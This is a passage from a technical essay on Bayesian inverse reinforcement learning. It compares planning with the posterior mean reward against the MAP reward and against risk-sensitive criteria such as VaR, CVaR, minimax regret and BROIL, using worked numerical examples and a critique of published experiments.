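The optimal policy for the mean reward takes x in state 1 and y in state 2. Its larger loss is 0.5 under X and 1 under Y, so its expected largest loss is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. Taking x in both states loses nothing under X and 1 in each state under Y, so its expected largest loss is only 0.4. This is lower because both losses occur under the same reward, and the maximum includes only one of them. The sum includes both, so the mean reward's policy has the lower expected total loss, 0.7 compared with 0.8. In this example the theorem fails for every p above about 1.24, including Euclidean distance (p = 2).

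A defender can reply that the sum is still the right measure. A robot begins each task in one state, so its expected loss is a weighted sum of the losses from the possible starting states. The proof covers any such weights, and the robot doesn't need to know them because the same policy is best from every state. This is a good reply for a single user, but it is weaker if each starting state represents a different person and the designer wants to protect whoever fares worst.

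### A common scale for the candidates

Multiplying a single reward function by a positive number doesn't change which policies are best under it. In an average, however, a larger reward function counts for more. If every return under R1 is five times as large, the expected returns of the four routes become:

A: 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × (−20) = 21.6

B: 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × (−10) = 8.2

C: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.0

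D: 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × (−4) = 21.3

The robot now takes route A, although the ranking of the routes under R1 and all three posterior probabilities are unchanged. The choice changes once the multiplier exceeds 4.7. Multiplying all three rewards by 5 would not have changed the choice, which is why Ramachandran and Amir can safely rescale the mean after computing it.

The candidate rewards don't need a common zero point. Adding 25 to every return under R3 raises the expected return of each route by 5, so D still has the highest. Potential shaping also doesn't change which route is best if the robot stays in the same environment.

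The computer scientist Craig Boutilier studied this problem for software that asks users about their preferences. When a user's utility function is uncertain, such software can average each option's expected utility over the possible functions and choose the option with the highest average. Boutilier (2003) calls this average "expected expected utility" and warns that the resulting decisions depend on exactly how one represents each function. He uses the axioms of decision theory to work out when the average makes sense.

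Under the softmax likelihood, the demonstrator's mistakes offer a defence of the posterior mean. If beta is known, they reveal the scale of the reward, so R1 and five times R1 are separate hypotheses, and the posterior probabilities already account for the evidence about scale. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a known beta and note that this is usual in related work. The defence fails if beta is unknown or the demonstrator never makes mistakes.

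The designer can also fix the scale by convention, for example by giving the best route a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0 under each reward. Route D then has an average of 0.73, ahead of A at 0.50, B at 0.45 and C at 0.20. But this convention makes the result depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose a fifth route returns −190 under R1 and equals the worst existing route under R2 and R3. Rescaling then shrinks the differences between the original routes under R1 to almost nothing, and B overtakes D, 0.87 to 0.85. It is better to set the scale by something that means the same under every candidate reward, such as the value of a minute or a dollar, if the designer can find one.

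### When more evidence can arrive

The proof of Theorem 3 averages over a fixed posterior. If the robot can learn more about the reward while it acts, some actions are valuable because of what they reveal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) separates a learning phase, in which a person and a robot take turns, from a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone and sees no further evidence. The paper extends Ramachandran and Amir's theorem only to the deployment phase.

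In their example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot's prior over θ is uniform from 0 to 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is above 2/3. If the person makes two staples, θ must lie between 0 and 1/3, and its posterior mean is 1/6. The robot acts as if θ were exactly 1/6 and makes 90 staples, for an expected value of 75. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, for a value of 50. Averaged over the three possible demonstrations, the expected value is 66.7. Without a demonstration, the mean of θ is 1/2 and the best the robot can do is 50, so watching the person raises the expected value by 16.7.

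A person who knows the robot will learn from the demonstration should also act differently. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each is worth 1, so an ordinary demonstrator would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. A person who understands this makes one of each, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that experienced users will often depart from the behaviour that IRL assumes, because a more informative demonstration serves them better.

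A robot that replaces its posterior with the mean reward no longer has a reason to learn about the true reward. On the four routes, D appears to have zero loss under the mean reward. Under the full posterior, D has an expected loss of 2.8, which is also the most reward the robot should give up for an answer that reveals the true reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* notes more generally that replacing an unknown reward with its expectation preserves expected utility but not Bayesian regret, the policy loss averaged over the possible rewards.

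*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an assistant that has to book a flight for Alice. The flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours, respectively. Alice says she wants the shortest one, but she has usually preferred cheaper flights. One candidate reward subtracts 1 per dollar and 9 per hour, and the other subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. If the two are equally likely, their mean subtracts 5 per dollar and 5 per hour, so the assistant books the five-hour flight for an expected reward of −35. If it first asks Alice which reward is right, it can book the one-hour or the nine-hour flight accordingly and get −18 in either case. It should therefore ask unless the interruption would lower Alice's reward by more than 17.

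Asking isn't always possible, and a household robot can't settle every question before it starts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that nobody wants a robot that must learn how to paint the walls before it will bake a cake. They suggest that it get on with useful work but keep its options open. Their rule gives each action a penalty equal to

E[max(Q(s, do nothing) − Q(s, a), 0)]

where the expectation is over the possible rewards. The penalty is large for actions that ruin something the user may turn out to want. The robot subtracts a multiple of it only when choosing its next action, so it can begin an ambitious plan and pause just before an irreversible step.

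Defenders of the mean can accept all this and keep the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot can act optimally using only the state of the world and its belief about the reward. One can therefore treat the reward as a hidden part of the state and look for the policy with the highest expected return, including the return from later learning. Only the shortcut of planning with one fixed reward fails. The full problem is much harder to solve, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that existing methods needed too much computation. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues have since given the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated interactions in which an assistant sees only the person's actions (*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*).

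Acting on the current posterior mean is still optimal at each step if the robot will receive no more evidence, or if its actions don't affect what it will learn and no choice closes off later options.

### Attitudes to risk

Maximising expected return treats a certain 2 as equal to an even chance of 0 or 4. Of the four routes, C always returns 2, while D returns 8, 7 or −4. Even if D returned −19 under R3, its expected return would be 2.3, still the highest of the four, but many people would then choose C. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues warn that maximising expected return may not be sufficient where safety is critical, although it remains a standard choice. In their 2026 work on Q-based variational IRL, Bajgar and colleagues use both a policy that maximises expected return and one that maximises the average return over the worst 10% of cases.

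One defence is that the returns should already include the user's attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes one argument for maximising expected utility that uses representation theorems. These theorems show that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. A cautious person's utility rises less with each extra gain, so their caution is reflected in the utilities of the outcomes and they can still choose by expected utility.

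Demonstrations can reveal some of this caution. Suppose a demonstrator regularly chooses a guaranteed delivery of two parcels over an even chance of none or four. This choice is consistent with maximising expected return if four parcels are worth less than twice as much as two. But it concerns chance events in the environment. The demonstrator knows what they want and never had to choose how a robot should act without that knowledge.

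A designer can add caution by applying a curved function to each return before averaging, but the proof of Theorem 3 then fails because the transformed return isn't linear in the reward. With 1 − exp(−J/10), where J is the return, the robot still takes D. With the more cautious 1 − exp(−J/4), it takes C. This approach also requires returns under the different reward functions to share a zero point. Adding 25 to every return under R3 would make the bad outcomes look harmless, and the more cautious robot would go back to D.

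The encyclopedia's other argument is that the average result of many independent gambles approaches the expected value. This works for a company with 1,000 customers whose rewards are R1, R2 and R3 in proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If its robots always take route D, the company will average about 5.3 per delivery. The argument doesn't work for one customer who receives 1,000 deliveries, because that customer has the same reward every time and the average will be 8, 7 or −4. If R3 is the true reward, the robot will make the same mistake 1,000 times unless someone corrects it.

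## Experiments that set the mean against the mode

By Theorem 3, the mean reward gives the best expected return, but many researchers use the MAP reward. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, note that Bayesian IRL often optimises for one or the other. The case for the MAP reward rests largely on Choi and Kim's 2011 comparison of the two. A survey, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), repeats their objection to the mean as an established result, as does *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), in almost the same words.

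### The argument against averaging

Choi and Kim note that the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error over all possible rewards, including infinitely many whose best policies contradict the demonstrations. Because the mean averages over these rewards too, its own best policy may contradict the demonstrations. They conclude that the MAP reward is more robust because it involves no averaging.

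Both premises are correct, but the number of contradictory rewards doesn't matter, because the posterior weights them by probability, and infinitely many rewards can have a total probability of 0.01%.

One example is enough to prove the third step, which is only that a contradiction is possible. The conclusion about the MAP reward is weaker, because a mode can also contradict the demonstrations. Suppose the prior for how much more a person values tea than coffee is Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the person then chooses coffee once. With beta at 1, the most probable difference falls only from 3 to about 2.1, so a robot that follows the MAP reward still brings tea.

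Choi and Kim's argument also depends on the unstated premise that a good reward should lead to the demonstrated actions. This is reasonable if the demonstrator never errs. But the softmax likelihood assumes that some demonstrated actions are mistakes, and a policy that matched every demonstrated action would copy those mistakes.

### Five states in a row

Choi and Kim's example has five states in a row, s1 to s5, and a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The other always leads to s1. The true reward is 0.1 in s1, 1 in s5 and 0 in between, so the optimal policy is to choose the first action in every state. The observer knows the three middle rewards and has to estimate those in s1 and s5, which must lie between 0 and 1. Each of these two has a Gaussian prior with a variance of 1, centred on its true value. The observer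 sees the optimal action for every state.

If a move off either end leaves the agent where it is, heading right is optimal in every state only when the reward in s5 is at least 3.9 times the reward in s1. The MAP reward meets this condition, as do 13% of the possible reward pairs, but the posterior mean does not. The optimal policy for the mean takes the second action in s1, or in both s1 and s2 if the prior is uniform. An agent in s1 then stays there forever and earns a return of 1.0 under the true reward, compared with 2.1 for heading right.

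The example shows that the mean can contradict the demonstrations and that this can hurt performance. But the set-up also favours the mode. Choi and Kim say that the prior mean equals the true reward, but this is no longer true once they restrict the rewards to between 0 and 1, which removes about two thirds of each Gaussian and moves the prior means to 0.47 and 0.54. The true reward in s5 is also at the edge of its range, which a mode can reach but a mean cannot. With a uniform prior, the MAP reward is exactly 0 in s1 and 1 in s5, because moving the rewards towards these values always makes all the recorded actions look better.

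The evidence is also weak under the softmax model. Under the true reward, one wrong action in s1 lowers the return by only 0.11 if the agent acts optimally afterwards. A demonstrator with a beta of 1 would so often err that it would head right from s1 only 53% of the time and choose correctly in all five states only 19% of the time. Choi and Kim don't give beta or the length of the record for this example. With a beta of 1, one recorded action per state and a uniform prior, the posterior mean is about 0.25 for s1 and 0.64 for s5. About half of the posterior probability is still on rewards that make at least one recorded action a mistake.

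An agent in s1 earns about 2.5 by staying there and 1.9 by heading right, averaged over that posterior. Staying is therefore the better choice given this posterior, although it is wrong under the true reward. More records without mistakes would move the mean towards the same corner as the mode, and the two policies would eventually agree.

### The gridworld study

For a larger test, Choi and Kim divided grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 cells into square regions, each with its own reward weight. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. The true weights came from a Gaussian distribution, and an optimal demonstrator supplied 10 trajectories of 50 steps. The table gives averages over 10 such data sets. Both methods used the softmax likelihood, with either a uniform prior or the true Gaussian one, and Ramachandran and Amir's sampler computed the mean.

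| Prior | Features | Distance from true weights: mean | Distance from true weights: MAP | Policy loss: mean | Policy loss: MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 36 | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| Uniform | 64 | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| Uniform | 144 | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Uniform | 256 | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| Gaussian | 36 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian | 64 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
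| Gaussian | 144 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian | 256 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Choi and Kim's claim that the MAP reward is "consistently better" on both measures holds with the Gaussian prior but not with the uniform one. With the uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true weights at all four sizes and had a lower policy loss with 64 features.

The distances from the true weights are a poor guide to how useful the rewards are. With 576 features, maximum margin planning came within 2.38 of the true weights and had a policy loss of 13.72, while the MAP reward with the Gaussian prior came within 2.40 and had a policy loss of 0.40. Both distances are suspiciously close to 2.4, which is what guessing zero for every weight would give if the weights had a standard deviation of 0.1. But Choi and Kim state that 0.1 was the variance. A guess of zero would then be off by about 7.6,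 and getting within 2.4 would be remarkable with only 500 recorded steps for 576 weights.

Policy loss is the better measure, and the MAP reward has the lower loss in seven of the eight rows. But some of the losses look noisy. With 36 features, the mean had a loss of 2.21 with the true prior and 1.38 with the wrong one, and the same reversal occurs with 64 features. A correct prior should help on average, but ten data sets may have been too few to show this, and Choi and Kim give no standard errors for these results.

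The MAP reward had a clearer advantage in computing time. The sampler needed many more steps than gradient ascent and had to solve a planning problem at each one. Choi and Kim report no results for the mean with 576 or 1,024 features.

### The car race

In Choi and Kim's second experiment, a simulated car drives around a track to reach a goal. Its controls work 90% of the time at low speed and 60% of the time at high speed. One demonstrator prefers to drive slowly and stay on the track, and another likes driving fast. The prior for each weight is a Gaussian with variance 1, centred on 1 for the goal and 0 for everything else. The observer receives 10 data sets of five trajectories from each demonstrator.

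Both methods recovered the slow driver's weights well and led to the slow driver's policy. The results for the fast driver were different:

| | Goal | Off track | Stationary | Low speed | High speed | Steps to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 20.41 |
| Mean | 0.96 | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.12 | 0.32 | 32.98 |
| MAP | 1.00 | −0.19 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.29 | 24.77 |

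A car that followed the mean reward spent 22 steps at high speed, compared with 16 for the MAP reward and 12 for the demonstrator. The difference in steps is statistically significant. Choi and Kim attribute the extra time at high speed to the mean reward's larger ratio of high-speed weight to goal weight.

The two sets of weights are only about 0.05 apart, though, while each is about 0.3 from the true weights. Both make high speed roughly three times as valuable as it really was. Most of the error therefore comes from something the methods share, such as the likelihood, the prior or the small amount of data. The small difference between the two sets of weights still changed the car's behaviour considerably, because the best policy can change abruptly as the weights change.

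The prior also helped the MAP reward here. Choi and Kim had centred it on the true goal weight, and the MAP estimate of that weight stayed at the centre, hardly varying between data sets. The comparison covers only two sets of true weights. The guarantees for the mean concern an average over all the rewards that the prior allows, so a different estimate can easily do better for one particular driver.

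### How the mode can win

If true rewards come from the prior and the demonstrator follows the softmax model, no estimate has a lower expected squared error than the exact posterior mean, and no policy has a lower expected loss than the one that is optimal for that mean. If the MAP reward consistently does better over many trials, at least one of these assumptions must be false, or the computed mean must be inaccurate.

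Sampling error alone could explain the distances in the Gaussian rows. Let V be the posterior variance, summed over all weights. The exact mean has an expected squared error of V. The average of n independent samples varies around the exact mean, which adds V/n:

expected squared error = V × (1 + 1/n)

The MAP reward instead adds the squared distance between the mode and the mean. In a Gaussian posterior the two coincide, so the MAP reward beats any finite average of samples. With the Gaussian prior, the squared distances for the sampled mean are 7% to 11% larger than those for the MAP reward. A sampler would produce a gap of this size if its whole run were worth only 9 to 14 independent samples. Even a long run can be worth so few, because each reward the sampler visits differs little from the one before.

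Choi and Kim compared the methods again in their 2015 paper, using 20 runs per setting. They measured the policy loss averaged over all starting states, which Theorem 3 does cover, instead of the distance between rewards. The MAP reward again did better than the sampled mean.

This test doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either. The sampler stopped after 20,000 steps. A 24 × 24 grid had 144 weights, so if the sampler changed one weight at a time, as PolicyWalk does, it would have proposed about 139 changes to each. A random walk of 139 steps typically ends only about 12 steps from where it started. The prior was also wrong because it treated every region's reward as a draw from a standard normal distribution, when only 30% of the regions had received such a reward.

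The likelihood was probably a bigger problem. The demonstrator was optimal, but both methods assumed a beta of 1. When Choi and Kim estimated beta as well, it came out much higher than 1, which helps explain why that method had a lower policy loss. They also tested demonstrators who chose at random among all actions whose values were within some margin of the best. With beta fixed at 1, the policy loss was lowest at an intermediate margin, because a somewhat careless demonstrator fitted the method's assumptions better than a perfect one.

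The five-state example shows why a beta that is too low can hurt the mean more than the mode. With a uniform prior, the MAP reward is at the same corner for every beta. But a low beta makes each recorded action weaker evidence, so the posterior stays wide and its mean stays closer to the middle of the range. If the demonstrator never errs, the mean therefore fits the demonstrations less well than the mode does.

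This is an advantage for the MAP reward when the observer underestimates the demonstrator, but it isn't a general defect of averaging. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by drawing rewards from the prior, simulating demonstrators with the assumed beta, and using problems small enough to compute the mean exactly. By Theorem 3, the mean should win this test on average, so it would be more useful to then change beta or the prior gradually and measure how quickly each method gets worse.

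### When the mean agrees with the demonstrator

If the demonstrator never errs and the observer knows its action in every state, the demonstrator's policy is optimal under the posterior mean reward. The rewards that make this policy optimal form one of Choi and Kim's optimality regions, which are defined by linear inequalities. Any weighted average of rewards that satisfy these inequalities also satisfies them, and the posterior mean is such an average.

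A set with this property is called convex. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes the set of rewards consistent with a fully observed policy as convex. Observing the same demonstrator in a second environment adds more linear inequalities, so the set becomes smaller but remains convex. If a posterior gives zero probability to every reward outside a convex set, its mean must lie inside that set.

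The observer only needs to know how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action, not what it would do in states it never reaches. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes the rewards consistent with these frequencies as those under which no other policy would earn more. This condition is again a set of linear inequalities.

In the five-state example, suppose the observer rules out every reward that makes a recorded action a mistake and gives the others equal weight. The remaining rewards form a triangle, and their mean is about 0.09 for s1 and 0.67 for s5. The s5 value is 7.8 times the s1 value, well above the required 3.9, so the optimal policy for the mean reward moves right in every state. The conflict in Choi and Kim's version arises because their likelihood leaves some probability on rewards outside the triangle.

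The mode can be a problem even when the demonstrator makes no errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) starts from a Gaussian prior, removes all rewards that violate the inequalities, and finds the MAP reward by convex optimisation. If the prior is centred on zero, the MAP reward is zero everywhere, which is as useless as the identical result from maximum margin planning without its margin term. The mean of the same posterior lies inside the set of remaining rewards and favours the demonstrated actions, as long as that set has an interior.

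The set of possible rewards can remain convex even when the demonstrator makes mistakes. Suppose the observer knows only that the demonstrator's policy loss is at most ε. This loss is a convex function of the reward, so the loss under an average of several rewards can't exceed the average of the losses under each. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* shows that this bound also reduces to linear inequalities. Under the softmax likelihood, by contrast, even rewards under which the demonstrator made huge mistakes keep some probability.

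With enough data, a softmax demonstrator causes no conflict either. The rewards that fit a fully known softmax policy differ only in the state values V(s), and the reward is linear in those values, so an average of them also fits the policy. This is why planning with Lazzati and Metelli's softmax centroid gives an optimal policy in the original environment.

The set of rewards consistent with a record may not be convex if the record contains only isolated actions, even when the demonstrator never errs. Amin and Singh define a reward as consistent with a partial record if some complete policy agrees with the record and is optimal under that reward. Each possible completion gives a convex set of rewards, but the union of these sets need not be convex.

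Suppose a woman passes a snack worth 1 to her and enters a canteen that serves only fish and meat. The record ends before she chooses a dish. Two reward functions explain why she went in. In one, fish is worth 2 to her and meat −2, and in the other the values are reversed. If the two are equally likely, each dish has a mean reward of 0, so the optimal policy for the mean reward is to take the snack, which contradicts the only action on record.

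A robot that has to fetch her lunch, and can't ask what she likes, should still take the snack, because the snack is certain to be worth 1 and either dish has an expected value of 0. The canteen was the right choice for her because she knew which dish she wanted. If the fish reward were slightly more probable than the other, a robot using the MAP reward would go into the canteen for fish. This would match her recorded action, but the expected value of the fish would still be close to 0. If the record included her choice of dish, it would rule out one of the two rewards, and a robot using the mean reward would then go into the canteen as well.

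## Criteria that weigh the worst part of the posterior

Planning with the posterior mean sends the delivery robot along route D, which has the highest expected return but a return of −4 if R3 is the true reward. Someone who can't accept that outcome needs a criterion that gives more weight to the rewards under which a policy does badly.

The simplest criterion is the worst-case return, the lowest return a policy earns under any reward that is still possible. A maxmin method picks the policy with the highest worst-case return. Among the four routes, that is C, whose return is always 2. It would pick C even if R3 had a posterior probability of one in a million.

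Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) come from finance, and both use the posterior probabilities. The VaR at the worst q% is the highest return that a policy reaches or exceeds with a posterior probability of at least (100 − q)%. Route D returns at least 7 with probability 0.8, so its VaR at the worst 25% is 7. CVaR is the average return over the worst q% of the posterior. For route D, the worst 50% consists of R3 and R2, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−4) + 0.3 × 7)/0.5 = 2.6.

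| Route | Worst-case return | VaR, worst 25% | CVaR, worst 20% | CVaR, worst 50% | Largest policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | 2 | −20 | −6.8 | 22 |
| B | −10 | 3 | −10 | −2.2 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| D | −4 | 7 | −4 | 2.6 | 6 |

CVaR at the worst 20% equals the worst-case return here because R3 has a probability of exactly 0.2. It selects C until q reaches 44%, then selects D. VaR at the worst 25% selects D and would still select it if D returned −4,000 under R3, because VaR doesn't depend on how bad the returns below the chosen quantile are.

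These criteria account for uncertainty about the reward but not for chance events. The return already averages over those events, so a route that returned 16 or 0 with equal probability under every reward would count as a certain 8.

### Why VaR is hard to optimise

The VaR of a fixed policy is easy to estimate by drawing rewards from the posterior, computing the policy's return under each, and taking the quantile of those returns. This makes VaR useful for bounding the loss of a policy that has already been chosen. Finding the policy with the highest VaR is much harder. Delage and Mannor (2010) proved in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* that this problem is NP-hard for general reward distributions.

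VaR is hard to optimize because the search must choose which rewards to ignore. With 2,000 equally weighted samples, a policy can do arbitrarily badly on about 100 of them without lowering its VaR at the worst 5%, and there are about 10¹⁷¹ ways to pick 100. A gradual search can also fail, because mixing two policies with high VaR may produce one with low VaR. Suppose three rewards are equally likely. Policy X returns −10 under the first and 5 under the others, and policy Y returns −10 under the second and 5 under the others. At the worst 40%, both have a VaR of 5. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between them has an expected return of −2.5 under each of the first two rewards, so its VaR is −2.5. CVaR improves from −7.5 for either policy to −2.5 for the mix.

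Delage and Mannor found an exception, which *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* also describes. If the rewards are jointly Gaussian, the return of any policy is Gaussian too, and its VaR at the worst 5% is

mean return − 1.645 × standard deviation of return

The mean is linear in the policy's expected visits to each state and action, and the standard deviation is convex in them, so the expression is concave and standard software can maximise it. However, posteriors in inverse reinforcement learning are rarely Gaussian, because the softmax likelihood contains optimal Q-values.

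### The largest policy loss

The last column of the table compares each route with the best one under the same reward. Route C is optimal under R3 but loses 8 under R1. Route D never loses more than 6, so it has the smallest worst-case loss.

The robot can do better by choosing at random. If it takes D with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, its expected loss is 4 under R1, 3.7 under R2 and 4 under R3. No other mix has a largest loss below 4. Each route's average loss over R1 and R3 is 11 for A, 9.5 for B, and 4 for both C and D. Any mix therefore averages at least 4 over these two rewards, so it must lose at least 4 under one of them.

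This criterion is called minimax regret. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) apply it to a designer who can give only upper and lower bounds on rewards. They prefer it to maxmin because it penalises a policy under some reward only if another policy would have done better under that same reward. It also guarantees that if the chosen policy's largest loss is 4, no other policy can beat it by more than 4, whichever of the possible rewards is the true one.

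Their algorithm alternates between two steps. The first finds the policy that minimises the largest loss over a short list of rewards. The second searches all possible rewards for the one under which that policy loses the most, and adds it to the list. The algorithm stops when the second step finds no reward that gives a larger loss. In their tests it needed few rounds, but each search took a lot of computation, with a binary variable for every action in every state. According to Lazzati and Metelli, the search is difficult because the best policy's return is a convex function of the reward, and convex functions are generally hard to maximise. With a finite set of posterior samples, the search is unnecessary because one can compute the best return under each sample in advance.

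Regret, unlike maxmin, has the weakness of depending on options nobody would take. Suppose a fifth route returns 9 under R3 and −50 under the other two rewards. It is a terrible choice, but it raises D's loss under R3 from 6 to 13. C's largest loss is still 8, so a robot that picks a single route now prefers C to D. Regan and Boutilier mention that Leonard Savage, the statistician who suggested the criterion, did not endorse it.

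### Returns need a reference point

Adding 20 to every return under R3 changes the four routes' returns to 0, 10, 22 and 16. No behaviour could reveal this change. CVaR at the worst 20% is now 0 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 7 for D, so it selects D instead of C. The policy losses and the choice under the posterior mean stay the same.

A cautious planner that uses returns must therefore decide what counts as zero under each reward. One way is to subtract the return of some reference policy, but the choice of reference can determine the answer. If the reference is route A, then A scores 0 under every reward, while each of the others scores below 0 under R1, where A is best, so maxmin selects A. In the same way, it selects B, C or D when that route is the reference.

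Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, ran into this problem with a robot that doubts its own reward function. Their designer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and she forgets that there may be lava. The robot treats her reward as evidence about what she wants. Its likelihood is

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

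Training contained no lava, so the reward for lava did not affect behaviour there, and its posterior stays close to its prior. The robot then samples reward functions from the posterior and looks for a path that does well under the worst of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that setting the features of one action to zero makes a maxmin robot choose that action unless another is better under every sampled reward. They conclude that "rewards need a reference point" and try three:

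- The starting state gets a value of zero under every reward. A robot that is very unsure then tends to stay where it is.
- The average features from training get a value of zero. The robot then tends to repeat what it would have done in training.
- Each path's reward is reduced by log Z, the normalising constant of the path model of Ziebart and colleagues. The score is then the log-probability of the path.

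The second did best in an informal comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because the test maps resembled the training map, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), still lists comparison with reference features as one of several options.

They also had to decide whether to use one worst-case reward function for the whole path or a separate one for each step. For the gardener who cares about exactly one of three flowerbeds, driving over that bed has a reward of −9. If one reward function applies to the whole path, driving over all three beds has a worst case of −9. If the planner picks the worst reward function separately at each step, it calculates −27, although no possible reward function gives that total. It would then accept a detour with a reward of −12 to avoid a loss that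 cannot exceed 9.

The step-by-step version nevertheless worked better in their tests, which they attributed to having few samples. If each of three terrains independently has its worst value in one sample out of ten, only one sample in a thousand has the worst value for all three. The step-by-step planner needs just one bad sample for each terrain, so its extra pessimism made up for a poor approximation of the posterior.

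On test maps with 5% lava, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took Alice's reward literally. Both did worse when Alice defined her reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could misclassify lava as the target.

### Games against an adversary

Maxmin methods for demonstrations are older than inverse reward design. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use the demonstrator as the reference point. Their method is MWAL, which Choi and Kim later reinterpreted as a search for a posterior mode. An apprentice chooses a policy π, possibly a random mix of several, and an adversary chooses feature weights w:

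maximise over π the minimum over w of w · μ(π) − w · μ(demonstrator)

Because the weights can't be negative, the designer has to know whether each feature is good or bad. For any fixed weights, some policy does at least as well as the demonstrator. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same whether the weights or the mix of policies is chosen first, so the apprentice has a single mix of policies that does at least as well as the demonstrator under all allowed weights.

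MWAL approximates this mix. It starts with equal feature weights. In each round, it plans a policy for the current weights, then lowers the weights of features on which that policy did well compared with the demonstrator, which forces later policies to improve on the remaining features. It outputs a random mix of the policies from all rounds. The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

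In a driving simulation, one demonstrator drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. MWAL drove just as fast but had 0.5. A second demonstrator drove slowly, had 2.23 collisions per second and often left the road, whereas MWAL drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road. MWAL did equally well with no demonstrator, by maximising the worst-case return itself. So in the second case the good result came from the designer's knowledge that collisions are bad, not from the demonstrations. If the designer doesn't know the sign of any feature and includes each one with both signs, the guaranteed advantage over the demonstrator drops to zero and the apprentice copies the demonstrator.

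The adversary in this game can choose weights under which the demonstrations are far from optimal. In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) allow only rewards under which the demonstrator's return is within ε of the best possible, and maximise the worst-case return over those rewards. They illustrate the difference between this method and Syed and Schapire's with two routes. The demonstrator takes the top route, which returns 100 under one reward and 70 under another. The bottom route returns 90 under both. Syed and Schapire's method stays with the top route because the bottom one returns 10 less than the demonstrator under the first reward. With ε set to 25, both rewards are allowed, and the method of Huang and colleagues takes the bottom route because its worst-case return is 90, compared with 70 for the top route.

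Minimax regret also favours the bottom route, whose largest loss is 10, compared with 20 for the top route. But adding 30 to both returns under the second reward would flip the maxmin choice, because the top route's worst case would become 100 while the bottom route's would stay at 90. Huang and colleagues fix the zero point by requiring features to lie between 0 and 1 and allowing no constant term in the reward. Whether this zero is sensible depends on what the features measure.

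Their problem has infinitely many possible rewards, but they prove that any program that can plan for one reward at a time can solve it in polynomial time. A second, simpler algorithm has a gap from the best worst-case return that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

### A linear program for the mean and the tail

Brown and colleagues wanted something between the mean, which ignores risk, and maxmin, which ignores probability. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), maximises a blend:

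λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR

With λ = 1 this is posterior mean planning, and with λ = 0 it considers only the tail. They write the worst 5% as α = 0.95. On the four routes, with CVaR at the worst 20%, route C scores 2 for every λ. Route D scores 5.3λ − 4(1 − λ), which is higher than route C's score when λ exceeds about 0.65.

To find the best policy, BROIL first describes each policy by its occupancies. The occupancy u(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The return under a sampled reward Rᵢ is then linear in u:

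xᵢ = Σ u(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a), summing over all states and actions

Not every set of nonnegative numbers is a possible set of occupancies. The visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

Σ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′)

The first sum runs over actions in s, the second runs over all previous states and actions, and p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. Any nonnegative u that satisfies these equations corresponds to a policy that takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a)/Σ u(s, b).

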